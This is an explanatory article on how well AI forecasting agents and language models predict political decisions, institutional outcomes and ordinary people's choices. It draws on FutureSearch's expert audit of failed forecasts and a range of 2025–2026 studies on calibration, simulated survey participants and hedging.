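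The other case concerned direct talks between Israel and Lebanon. The speaker of Lebanon's parliament had declared that a US-led initiative had collapsed, and the agent gave a 3% probability that the two countries would announce talks by the end of the year. However, their military officers were already attending meetings run by UN peacekeepers, and the agent had cited an article about American pressure for direct talks. On 3 December, civilian representatives joined those meetings, which was enough for the question to resolve as yes.

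### Missing the reason to act now

A forecaster can also go wrong by overlooking an unstated motive. Brazil's lower house had repeatedly scheduled a bill on recycling and reuse during 2025 without voting on it. The Opus agent gave the bill a 30% chance of passing between mid-October and the end of December on its first run, and 35% on its second. The better forecaster gave it 70%, because Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, and the government would want an environmental law to show there. The house passed the bill on 29 October, 12 days before the summit opened.

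In its first run, the agent made 17 searches, mostly for bill numbers and procedural status, and none mentioned the summit or the climate. In its second run, it found material about COP30 but discounted it in favour of the bill's history of delay, so better searching alone would not have fixed the forecast. The agent also gave weight to industry complaints from 11 September, although it had read about a 24 September deal meant to resolve them.

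FutureSearch's *Claude can miss the motives of politicians* adds an American case in which the clue was the date a law took effect. From 1 January 2026, a California law would make it a misdemeanour for federal officers to wear masks during operations in the state. The agent gave a 25% chance that the Justice Department would sue before then, partly because the government could tell officers to ignore the law and defend them in court later. But officers who ignored the law would have risked prosecution from the day it took effect. This gave the department a strong reason to sue before that date, which it did.

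Another of FutureSearch's examples is less convincing. The agent gave a 25% chance that the US transportation department would announce a year's road-safety grants by the end of December, because advocacy groups had reported that the department was processing such grants at about a tenth of the previous administration's speed. On 23 December, the department announced $982 million for 521 communities. FutureSearch argues that officials had held the money back to announce it all at once under Trump's name. That may be true, but FutureSearch infers the motive from the outcome and cites no forecaster who predicted it.

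Liptay and colleagues also name institutional processes as a weakness, though they don't list them as a separate type of error. In the Brazilian case, for example, the official record showed that sessions had ended before the house reached the bill, and the agent treated these entries as evidence that it would not pass. But a bill that runs out of time has not lost a vote, and leaders who keep putting it on the agenda may well want it to pass. In Nigeria, the union's executive council decided whether to strike, so a threat from the union's president did not guarantee a strike.

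### Trusting a pattern after its cause has gone

The EU changed its nuclear sanctions on Iran in February, April, July and September 2025. In both runs, the Opus agent gave a 95% chance of another change between 15 October and the end of the year. The next change came in March 2026. FutureSearch's *History doesn't repeat itself as often as LLMs think* explains that the earlier changes led up to a legal deadline in October. The September package was comprehensive, so the EU had little reason to act again that year.

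The agent had noted that the package might reduce the need for further action, but decided that a long pause would break the established pattern. On its own, the pattern supported 95% only if the changes followed a regular schedule. If they came at random, four changes in nine and a half months would imply roughly a 65% chance of another in the next two and a half months. To choose between those figures, a forecaster has to know why the changes were happening.

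The same error can make a forecast too low. No New York mayoral election had reached 1.3 million ballots since 2001, so the agent gave the 2025 election a 25% chance of doing so. About 2.2 million people voted. Turnout in that year's primary had already matched turnout in recent general elections, and an independent candidate was courting voters who couldn't take part in the closed primary.

From reading failures, FutureSearch has the impression that agents rely too heavily on past patterns more often than they rely on them too little, but it has published no count of either error. The Nigerian case is also a warning against ignoring history, because the better forecaster's lower estimate was based partly on how the union had behaved after earlier warning strikes. The agent also used the union's history, but a less relevant part of it.

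### Judging only the most extreme version

Many forecasting questions count a mild version of an event as well as a severe one. If there is a 5% chance of a major attack and a 15% chance of only a minor one, the chance of any attack is 20%. An argument that a major attack is unlikely affects only the 5%.

The Opus agent made this error when it gave a 15% chance that the United States would carry out a drone strike or airstrike inside Venezuela between 15 October and the end of 2025. It cited air defences, opposition in Congress and too few troops for an invasion. On 24 December, a CIA drone hit an empty dock. Most of those objections hardly applied to such a strike. Even so, FutureSearch's *Agents sometimes catastrophize* describes the outcome as surprising. The agent had considered a covert CIA operation but assumed that it would not involve a strike from the air.

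The agent's forecast about nuclear inspections in Iran is a clearer mistake. The question was whether the UN's nuclear agency would inspect any Iranian facility other than the Bushehr power plant in the last quarter of 2025. The agent gave this a 7% chance, after describing at length how cooperation had broken down. But the dispute was mainly about the enrichment sites bombed in June. Iran had about thirteen other facilities under the agency's safeguards, and inspectors had been quietly visiting some of them since late August.

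FutureSearch also lists the Israel–Lebanon forecast here, because the agent treated direct negotiations as formal peace talks. The same miss therefore appears under two types of error. Both explanations fit, so any count of errors by type would depend on how the reviewer classified each case.

### Do models believe people too often?

The audit covered only forecasts that went badly, so it can't be used to answer this. Suppose an agent is asked 200 times whether someone will do what they announced, and each time it gives an 80% chance. If 160 of them follow through, the agent is perfectly calibrated. But a reviewer who sees only the other 40 cases will see an agent that kept believing people who then did something else. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that the review also missed forecasts that were right for the wrong reasons.

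Being more sceptical of threats can also make forecasts wrong. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, gave several models the news available on 27 February 2026, the day before American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Asked whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of force, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash leaned towards yes. They interpreted the military build-up mainly as leverage and gave weight to reports of progress in the Geneva talks. Treating a threat as a bargaining move made these forecasts less accurate, although it would have improved the Nigerian one.

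To measure an overall bias, researchers would need a sample chosen without regard to how the forecasts turned out. They could take every question in a large set where an actor had publicly stated a position. Coders who had seen neither the forecasts nor the outcomes would record what the actor had said and whether it was a threat, a refusal or a plan. The researchers could then convert each forecast into the probability that the actor would stick to the statement. If those probabilities averaged 80% but only 65% of the actors followed through, the model would be overestimating how often actors do what they say.

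FutureSearch has already published much of the material for such a study, including all 1,417 questions with background, research summaries and outcomes. The published forecasts come from its better forecaster, so a test of the Opus agent would also need that agent's forecasts. With 200 statements, the share of actors who followed through would be uncertain by five or six percentage points either way. Researchers would need a larger sample to compare threats with plans, which matters because a model could overestimate follow-through on one and underestimate it on the other, and the errors could cancel out in the combined result.

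### Companies, courts and legislatures

Such a sample exists for company mergers. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on 404 large takeovers announced between February and December 2025, included whether or not the forecasts went wrong. About 84% closed on the announced terms, so believing the announcement was usually right. This is weak evidence about union threats, because merger agreements often include fees for backing out.

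The study compared models' forecasts with market prices on whether a deal would end well for the target company's shareholders, either by closing or by attracting a higher bid. The models had the same detailed research on each deal but did no better than the market. GPT-5.1 scored 0.214 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.231, while probabilities derived from share prices and adjusted for calibration scored 0.199 (lower is better).

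Those scores can't show whether the models trusted announcements too much, because Jajal and colleagues gave good and bad endings equal total weight even though only about one deal in seven ended badly. A forecaster who gave every deal its average chance of a good ending, about 86%, would be well calibrated but would score about 0.38, much worse than always forecasting 50%. The weighting therefore penalises justified trust, though it suits investors, who lose heavily when a deal collapses.

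The team also had GPT-5 classify the 100 worst errors by its own forecaster, a version of GPT-4o trained on past deals. In 60 cases the forecaster lacked an important fact or had an outdated one, and in 20 it had the fact but gave it too little weight. It gave one deal an 81% chance without the information that an opposing shareholder owned more than 30% of the company. The Opus errors more often involved evidence that the agent had found, but the merger system had no access to the open web, so it was bound to miss more evidence. With hindsight, one can also easily name a missing fact for almost any failure.

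Nobody seems to have published a comparable test for layoffs or product launches. Companies can delay a launch without the penalties that often come with abandoning a merger, so the 84% figure is a poor guide to how often they launch on time.

The largest study of courts, *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to read documents and a statistical model to make the forecasts. The statistical model was trained on the earlier cases in a set of 102,721 American civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022, and tested on the later ones. It predicted whether the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only the record so far, and was right 61% of the time. Always predicting a loss would have done considerably worse, since plaintiffs lost 44% of cases across the whole sample.

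The forecasts were much better when the model was confident, with 95–97% proving right when it gave a win or a loss more than 90%. Business disputes and cases involving companies were among the hardest to predict, and adding more information about the judge and lawyers helped little in the unpredictable cases. Another forecaster might do better, but a very confident estimate about a corporate lawsuit is suspect unless something in the record clearly justifies it. Settlements also depend on private offers that neither statistical models nor chatbots have access to.

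There is less evidence on legislatures. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested predictions for 99 bills about AI, of which 38 passed. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of passed bills and the share of failed bills that a method predicts correctly. A model prompted with the text of the bill scored 0.80, while a rule based only on whether the bill was before the US Congress scored 0.86. The model's score rose to 0.89 when the prompt also included earlier events related to the bill. This is a weak test because the differences amount to a handful of bills, and the records of which models were used and how the bills were selected are incomplete. Still, it suggests that a model should be given the rate at which a legislature passes bills before it is given the text.

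In the same study, Le and colleagues asked models whether policies would help or harm particular groups. When they added descriptions of each group's activities and interests, DeepSeek-V3's score fell from 0.61 to 0.45 (higher is better). When they also added 16 examples from earlier policies, it rose to 0.72. Telling a model what an actor wants may therefore be less useful than showing it how similar cases turned out, although DeepSeek-V3 is now an old model.

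Models' apparent skill at predicting institutions may also come partly from memorised outcomes. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025), GPT-4o's balanced accuracy on UN Security Council votes fell from 0.675 for votes before its training cutoff to 0.528 for later ones.

### Do newer models make the same mistakes?

The expert audit covered one model, and the evidence about others from the same period is only indirect. Liptay and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rank ten forecasting habits by how prominent they were in each agent's written reasoning. Attention to the main decision-makers was among the top three in 43% of the better forecaster's explanations, 34% of the Opus 4.6 agent's and 16% of GPT-5.4's. This suggests that the problem wasn't unique to Opus. But the explanations differed in format, and an agent may consider a leader's motives without writing much about them.

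Li and colleagues give a more favourable picture of models from early 2026. On 42 questions about the first days of the Iran war, the models often gave little weight to public rhetoric. Iranian officials were threatening unlimited retaliation, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 predicted that Iran would aim at military targets, on the grounds that indiscriminate bombing would endanger the regime's survival. The models were less consistent in interpreting political signals. Gemini 3.1 Flash overestimated the chance that Britain would join the war, apparently because opposition politicians were demanding it. The researchers mainly interpreted the models' answers, so the study is better evidence that models can reason about incentives than that their forecasts were accurate.

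*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) reports similar problems in earlier models. Adding news improved their forecasts in some fields and worsened them in others. With news, the models could give too much weight to rumours and recent events. They also sometimes misread a question's terms, much as the Opus agent tends to judge a more extreme event than the one it was asked about.

The newest models have accuracy scores but no published expert audit. Claude Opus 5 did well on BTF-3 at giving low probabilities to events happening by a deadline, which may mean that it is less likely to overestimate the chance that announced plans will be carried out. But this is little evidence of how it would do on the Venezuelan, Lebanese and Brazilian cases, where the agent's probability that something would happen was too low.

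Researchers can't simply give the original 24 questions to newer models, because those models' training data may include the outcomes. A new audit could use BTF-3 instead, since most of the models FutureSearch has tested on it have training data that ends before its questions were asked.

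## How well do models predict ordinary people's choices?

Suppose a hospital union is about to hold a strike vote among its nurses. Someone might ask a model how one particular nurse will vote, what share of the nurses will vote yes, or how much a better pay offer would change that share. A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. If the offer would cut support from 62% to 55%, a model that forecasts 58% without the offer and 59% with it is off by only four points each time, but it wrongly predicts that the offer would increase support.

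In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used data from an experiment that tested 11 interventions meant to change climate attitudes and behaviour on 59,508 people in 62 countries. They gave three language models a profile of each participant and had them predict that person's answers. The language models' errors on individual answers were only 7% larger than those of two simple statistical models trained on human data, but their errors on how much each intervention changed people's answers were about twice as large. Across countries, the two kinds of error had a rank correlation of just 0.10, so accuracy on individual answers was a poor guide to accuracy on the interventions' effects.

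Li and Ji also chose the prompt that best reproduced individual answers. This made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine model-outcome combinations. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small and now old, so current models may make smaller errors. But the nurses' example shows that, in any model, accuracy on individual answers does not guarantee accuracy on effects.

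### Predicting how a population's answers divide

Researchers often score these forecasts by total variation distance. They take the gap between the forecast share and the actual share for each option, add up the gaps and halve the total. If a model forecasts that 75% of nurses will vote yes and 25% will vote no, and the actual result is 60% yes and 40% no, the distance is (0.15 + 0.15) ÷ 2 = 0.15, meaning 15% of the forecast votes would have to switch sides to match the result. A perfect forecast scores 0, and the worst possible score is 1.

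Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, used this distance to compare 45 models on 20 datasets, which cover opinions, personality tests, moral dilemmas and risky choices. Chat models gave a percentage for each answer option. The SimBench score compares their forecast with an even split between the options:

100 × (1 − model's distance ÷ even split's distance)

A perfect forecast scores 100, and an even split scores 0. In the nurses' ballot, an even split would be at a distance of 0.10, so the model that forecast 75% would score −50 despite picking the winning side. (In practice, SimBench divides by the even split's average distance across a dataset, because the formula fails when people really are evenly split.)

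The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 34.5, most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Larger models generally did better, so today's models may well score higher. More reasoning did not help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell to 39.5 when it reasoned before answering.

In SimBench, models predicted stated opinions better than choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. Even those choices were hypothetical, so SimBench is weak evidence about what people do when they shop or vote. Li and Ji's data suggest one reason behaviour is harder to predict, which is that a model can overstate how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Belief in climate change had a correlation of only 0.11 with taking action among the human participants, but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated answers.

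SimBench also shows that instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, can make forecasts worse. Hu and colleagues compared 13 models before and after tuning. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The benefit disappeared when disagreement reached the equivalent of a split of about 75 to 25 between two options, and on the most divided questions tuning made forecasts worse. They attribute this to tuning rewarding a single best answer, which leads a model to put too much weight on one option.

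A forecast can get the average right and still be wrong about how people differ. If half of shoppers buy one packet of noodles and half buy five, a forecast that everyone buys three has the right average but is wrong about every shopper. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, found errors of this kind using an unpublished 2010 survey of Korean shoppers, which the models are unlikely to have seen in training. The survey asked people what they would buy under 12 promotions. Several models predicted the choice of brand well. But for the number of packets, every model did worse than a forecast that ignored the promotion and used the overall spread of human answers. The models did not have those answers, but a shop with sales records would have similar data.

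### What a profile adds

In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a framework called ReliMap to study profiles. They tested eleven models on four tasks: party preference, views on immigration, religious attitudes, and reactions on Chinese social media to the collapse of Luckin Coffee's share price. Without a profile, the total variation distance ranged from 0.128 to 0.831, and larger models were not consistently better. Some of this error probably arose because the models chose one answer at a time instead of giving percentages, so a model that leaned towards one answer would keep repeating it.

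Personal profiles improved predictions, but with diminishing returns. On party preference, giving GPT-4.1 a random fifth of the 100 available facts about each person raised its accuracy by 27%. The second fifth raised it by a further 12%, and the last fifth by only 4%. The most informative fifth of the facts carried about half of the predictive information, so a few well-chosen facts may improve predictions more than a long biography. But researchers need data on how similar people have answered to identify those facts.

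Longer profiles can also make the population forecast worse while improving individual forecasts. In 26% of the steps to a longer profile, one kind of accuracy rose while the other fell. The table shows one such step for a large Qwen3 model, from an eighth of the available facts to a quarter.

| View of immigration | People | Forecast with shorter profile | Forecast with longer profile |
|---|---|---|---|
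| Very bad | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Quite bad | 14.8% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| Neither | 35.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Quite good | 31.2% | 35.2% | 44.2% |
| Very good | 10.8% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Total variation distance | | 0.197 | 0.218 |

With the longer profile, the model's accuracy on individuals rose by about 9%. But it also put even more people under "quite good", where it had already put too many.

For example, suppose 100 nurses have identical profiles, and 60 of them will vote yes. A model that gives every nurse the most likely answer predicts 100 yes votes. It is right about 60 nurses, which is the best anyone could expect from those profiles, but it overestimates the yes vote by 40 percentage points. Another model predicts yes for 60 nurses picked at random and no for the rest. It gets the total exactly right, but on average it is right about only 52 nurses (60% of the 60 who will vote yes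 and 40% of the 40 who will vote no). Giving each nurse a 60% probability of voting yes avoids this trade-off, because those probabilities average 60%, the correct forecast for the ballot.

The same conflict appears in training. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained two open models on data from 210 experiments. Training on people's actual answers best matched the distribution of answers, while a method that contrasts one person's answer with another's predicted individuals most accurately.

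Simulating more people doesn't correct a model's bias. In ReliMap, the error stopped falling at about 50 to 100 simulated people, because a larger sample reduces only random noise. A simulated poll of 10,000 voters would have one-tenth the margin of error of a poll of 100, but could be just as far from the real result.

### Predicting one person's reaction

*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether models' confidence in predictions about individuals is justified, using comments on RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site. The researchers gave models between 3 and 72 of a reader's earlier reactions and had them predict whether the reader would like or dislike the next comment. They took the models' confidence from their token probabilities. As a simple statistical baseline, they used the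 share of the reader's earlier reactions that were likes, ignoring the comment itself.

They measured calibration by the expected calibration error, which here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Suppose a model makes 80 predictions with 90% confidence and gets 60 right (75%), then makes another 20 with 60% confidence and gets 12 right (60%). The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12.

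| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's past share of likes | 0.590 | 0.064 | 0.248 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.536 | 0.200 | 0.294 |
| Ministral 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.758 | 0.006 | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.687 | Not available | Not available |

Before fine-tuning, Ministral was on average about 74% confident but right only 54% of the time. Its confidence averaged 75% when it was right and 72% when it was wrong, which made it almost useless for spotting errors. A smaller version of the model was less accurate but better calibrated. Fine-tuning the larger model (training it further) on 57,185 reactions from other readers corrected most of its overconfidence and made it much more accurate.

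Losing to this baseline is a poor result because the baseline is weak. Likes made up 61% of the reactions, so always predicting a like would have been right about 61% of the time. Two small open models lost to the baseline, but Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite beat it without any extra training, so the failure does not extend to language models in general. Gemini's calibration is unknown because its interface does not show token probabilities. Schwager and colleagues trained and tested the fine-tuned model on the same site, so its calibration may not carry over to another.

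No model can predict individuals perfectly, partly because people are inconsistent. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, describe a project that simulated about 1,000 people from in-depth interviews. The simulations were 85% as accurate at reproducing people's survey answers as the people themselves were two weeks later. The 85% is relative to people's own consistency, so if people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would get 68% right.

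### When a model plays the person

A researcher can ask a model what someone will do, or tell it to play that person and see what it does. The two methods can give different answers. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) compared them in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* using the Trust Game, in which one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to give back.

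The researchers asked two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2 how traits such as age, education and political views would affect the amount sent. Then each model played the role of 50 invented people with those traits. For each trait, the researchers ranked the groups by how much the model had predicted they would send and by how much it sent when playing them. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.83 for Gemma 2, 0.50 for the larger Llama and zero for the smaller one. The models also greatly overestimated how much the traits would affect the amount sent. In games of several rounds, the models' predictions of their own moves were generally worse for later rounds.

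Instructions did not reliably fix the mismatch. When the researchers gave the models a pattern that differed from the models' own predictions, the models' play never correlated with that pattern above 0.40.

The study had no human players, so it can't show whether the predictions or the role-play came closer to real behaviour. The correlations are also rough, because a trait with only two values, such as US citizenship, can only have a correlation of 1 or −1. Newer models may be more consistent, but a simulated electorate can behave differently from the same model's direct forecast of how people will vote.

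### Predicting the effect of an experiment

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate Americans' responses in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 actual effects, matching or beating human forecasters. But a high correlation doesn't mean the predicted effect sizes are right. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points, and a model predicts 4, 8 and 12, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is four times the actual effect.

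In the version published in *Nature*, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) confirm that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. They also tested predictions of 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which compare many treatments at once. The correlations between predicted and actual effects were lower there, but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

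Newer models estimate the size of effects more accurately. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to predict the effects in economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, from the studies' published plans. The models predicted the effects directly, without simulating participants or searching the web. The 1,459 questions came from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-6 Astra, which Vivalt tested only on the 21 papers released from May onwards, had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, equivalent to less than one point on an exam with a standard deviation of 15 points.

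The error of 0.053 is small partly because most of the effects were small. Always forecasting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082. GPT-6 Astra's average squared error was about 40% lower than this benchmark's, which is a substantial improvement, though less striking than the 0.053 is by itself.

The models' uncertainty ranges were also fairly well calibrated. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the reported effect 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time. GPT-5.1's ranges were too narrow and contained it only 65% of the time.

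These results may overstate the models' accuracy, because Vivalt could use only studies with detailed plans and results that matched them closely. Forecasts also tended to be better when the plans were longer. A minister weighing a pay offer to a union has no trial plan to give the model, and Vivalt's results don't show how well the model would do without one.

### Can simulated participants stand in for people?

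Simulated participants are cheap and fast, and supporters suggest using them to try out many versions of a message, find confusing questions and choose which experiments to run with people. For these uses, a simulation may only need to get the direction of an effect right. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on three foreign-policy experiments, including one on whether people take more risks when a choice is framed as a loss. GPT-4o matched the direction of the human result in all three experiments on individuals and in five of six comparisons involving groups. This evidence is encouraging but thin. Coin flips would match at least five of six about 11% of the time, and the human results date from 2022, so they may have been in GPT-4o's training data.

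Models can differ widely in the size of the effect they predict. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) compared three models with 522 people who rated the accuracy of news headlines, some of which carried an AI-generated credibility label. The labels explained about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 17% in a small Llama model's. All three models reproduced the direction of the effect.

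Simulations can also find effects that don't exist. Hullman and colleagues describe a test of 156 published experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where the human study had found none. Suppose one model had both rates, and 20 of 100 proposed messages work. Its simulations would show an effect for about 16 of those 20, and for about 66 of the 80 that don't work. Only about a fifth of the messages selected this way would work, which is no better than choosing at random. A high replication rate therefore means little unless the false-positive rate is also known. This example is a worst case, because both rates are the highest among the models tested.

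Models may be worst at predicting the people whom surveys miss, whom some supporters hope simulation will reach. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) cites evidence that accuracy is usually highest in Western, English-speaking and richer countries. In SimBench, scores fell by almost 10 points when models predicted the answers of groups defined by religious practice, although Hu and colleagues had deliberately chosen questions on which groups differed.

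Past accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy in new situations. *Snake Oil or Panacea?* (Schlegelmilch and Dome, 2026) tested methods that use language models to predict behaviour from written descriptions of a task. Under new experimental conditions, the predictions could be badly wrong and sometimes reversed the true relationship, even though standard checks had not revealed a problem.

Hullman and colleagues therefore accept simulations for exploring ideas, but argue that they cannot replace people for confirming results. They prefer to combine simulated and human responses. Suppose a model predicts from members' profiles that 64% of a large union will vote to strike. The union then polls 200 randomly chosen members and finds 55% in favour. The model had predicted 62% for those 200, which is seven points too high, so subtracting seven points from its 64% gives a corrected estimate of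 57% for the whole union.

The correction removes the model's average bias if the polled union members are representative and answer honestly. The corrected estimate is more precise than the poll alone only if the model's predictions track real differences between members.

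## Do models hedge too much, and what does it cost?

Some forecasting systems have given probabilities that were too close to 50%, but current models don't generally seem to do this. On the BTF-2 questions about institutions, the more common error was expecting too much to happen. But an agent sometimes found good reasons to think an event was likely and still gave it a low probability.

### Which way a cautious answer moves

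Suppose the evidence supports a 90% chance that a union will strike. A cautious model might write that a strike "cannot be ruled out", which fits almost any probability and so can't be scored. It might estimate 70%, which is closer to 50% than the evidence warrants, or 30%, because most disputes end without a strike. Or it might decline to give a number.

A bias towards 50% and a bias towards "nothing will change" can move a forecast in opposite directions. If the evidence supports a 20% chance of a strike, a bias towards 50% might raise the forecast to 30%, while a bias towards no change might lower it to 10%. But if the question is whether a minister will still be in office in December, a bias towards no change raises the probability.

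Training can determine how readily a model refuses to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains models to answer or abstain at different levels of risk. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses one, and abstaining earns r points. Answering then has the higher expected score only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. If abstaining earns half a point, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. Abstaining when unsure makes sense for a quiz question, but much less for a forecast, because an unsure forecaster can say 55%.

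### Telling hedging from justified doubt

A single forecast of 70% doesn't reveal whether the forecaster hedged. If about 70% of the events given 70% happen, the doubt was justified, and if 90% of them happen, the forecaster was hedging. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) uses a model that separates forecasts too close to 50% from forecasts that are too low or too high throughout:

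log-odds of the event = α × log-odds of the forecast + β

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has α = 1 and β = 0. The table shows how often events would happen for some invented values.

| Fault in the forecasts | α | β | Events given 20% | Events given 50% | Events given 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 20% | 50% | 80% |
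| Too close to 50% | 1.73 | 0 | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Too extreme | 0.58 | 0 | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| Too high throughout | 1 | −0.7 | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| Too low throughout | 1 | 0.7 | 33% | 67% | 89% |

If every question asks whether something will change, a pull towards no change makes the forecasts too low throughout.

### What it costs to say 70% instead of 90%

If an event's true chance is q, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score (p − q)² higher than a forecast of q. Forecasting 70% when the true chance is 90% therefore worsens the expected score by 0.2², or 0.04.

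This penalty is large compared with the differences between current systems. The nine agents on FutureSearch's BTF-3 leaderboard score between 0.112 and 0.147 on yes-or-no questions, so hedging this much on every question would worsen an agent's score by more than the gap between first and last place. Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Opus 4.8 by only 0.014.

Mild hedging adds little to the penalty because errors are squared. Being five points off on every question adds only 0.0025. An increase of 0.010 could come from being ten points off on every question or, as Liptay and colleagues point out, 50 points off on one question in 25.

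The Brier score also understates the harm from hedging when events are rare. FutureSearch notes that the score barely changes between a forecast of 3% and one of 0.3%, though the odds differ tenfold. If 0.3% is right, forecasting 3% worsens the score by less than 0.001 on average. But a company that would lose $10 million in a strike has an expected loss of $300,000 at 3% and $30,000 at 0.3%, a difference that could easily decide whether it buys insurance.

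### Two conclusions that an agent backed away from

FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes cases from the expert audit of the Claude Opus 4.6 agent. In one, the New York turnout question, the agent erred by giving only a 25% chance of more than 1.3 million ballots. It had noted that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters as primaries. Multiplying the two gave 1.34 million, but the agent called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and discounted the result.

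FutureSearch regards this as a retreat from the right answer, but the calculated result was only 3% above the threshold, and a slightly lower ratio would have put it below. The calculation supported a forecast somewhat above 50%, so 25% was still too low.

The other case concerned whether the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution by the end of 2025 without an American veto. The agent gave this an 8% chance, though it noted that the United States could sponsor a resolution endorsing its own peace plan, as it had with Resolution 2735, and that Russia had publicly supported the plan. On 17 November, the Council adopted Resolution 2803, a US-sponsored text endorsing the plan, with 13 votes in favour and two abstentions. The 8% forecast is hard to defend. Being able to describe how an event might happen doesn't make it likely, but the agent also had evidence that two countries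 with vetoes backed the plan.

In both cases, the agent's forecast was too low, and moving it closer to 50% would have improved it. A standard correction for hedging, which multiplies the log-odds by about 1.73, would have made both forecasts worse by lowering them from 25% to 13% and from 8% to about 1%.

In another of FutureSearch's examples, the agent was overconfident rather than underconfident. It gave an 85% chance that Argentina's peso would fall by at least 8% by the end of the year, but the peso fell by about 5%. The peso rallied after the midterm election, a possibility the agent had barely discussed. A forecast closer to 50% would have scored better.

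These cases don't show how often such retreats happen, because the audit covered only forecasts that went badly. FutureSearch describes the pattern as rare.

Caution of this kind is often right. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how FutureSearch produced the questions behind BTF-2. When a large institution had announced plans to do something, questions about whether it would do so within three months almost always resolved as no.

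### Reading the calibration curves

A calibration curve plots the share of events that happened against the probability the forecaster gave them. On the diagonal, the two are equal. Bosse and colleagues label points above the diagonal underconfident and points below it overconfident. These labels can mislead at low probabilities. If events given 20% happen only 8% of the time, the point is below the diagonal and is labelled overconfident, even though the forecasts are too close to 50%. A forecaster who hedges towards 50% has a curve below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right.

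Liptay and colleagues report that the calibration curves of agents running Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 sag more than that of FutureSearch's own forecaster. They don't say which way the errors go, but a sagging curve is below the diagonal, so events happened less often than the agents forecast. This fits forecasts that were too high better than it fits hedging towards 50%, which would have put the right side of the curve above the diagonal.

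Earlier models made the same error on the original set of 1,499 questions. Bosse and colleagues found that five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave average forecasts of between 37% and 42%, while only 29.2% of the events happened. Most of the questions asked whether something new would happen, so a bias towards predicting no change would have made the average too low. Subtracting the average excess from every forecast would have improved the models' Brier scores by roughly 0.006 to 0.016. FutureSearch's forecaster largely avoided this error on BTF-2. FutureSearch (2026) reports that the forecaster's average forecast was 29.2% and that 27.3% of the events happened.

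General hedging could have worsened the Opus agent's Brier score by at most 0.005, because that was the whole calibration part of the score, which includes errors in every direction. But occasional hedging may not show up in a calibration curve. Suppose an agent gives 25% to ten events, nine with a true chance of 20% and one with a true chance of 70%. The average true chance is 25%, so the group looks perfectly calibrated, although the agent was badly wrong about one event. The mistake appears as lower refinement instead. The BTF-2 curves are therefore evidence against a general habit of hedging, but they can't rule out more cases like New York.

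### Where pushing forecasts outwards helped

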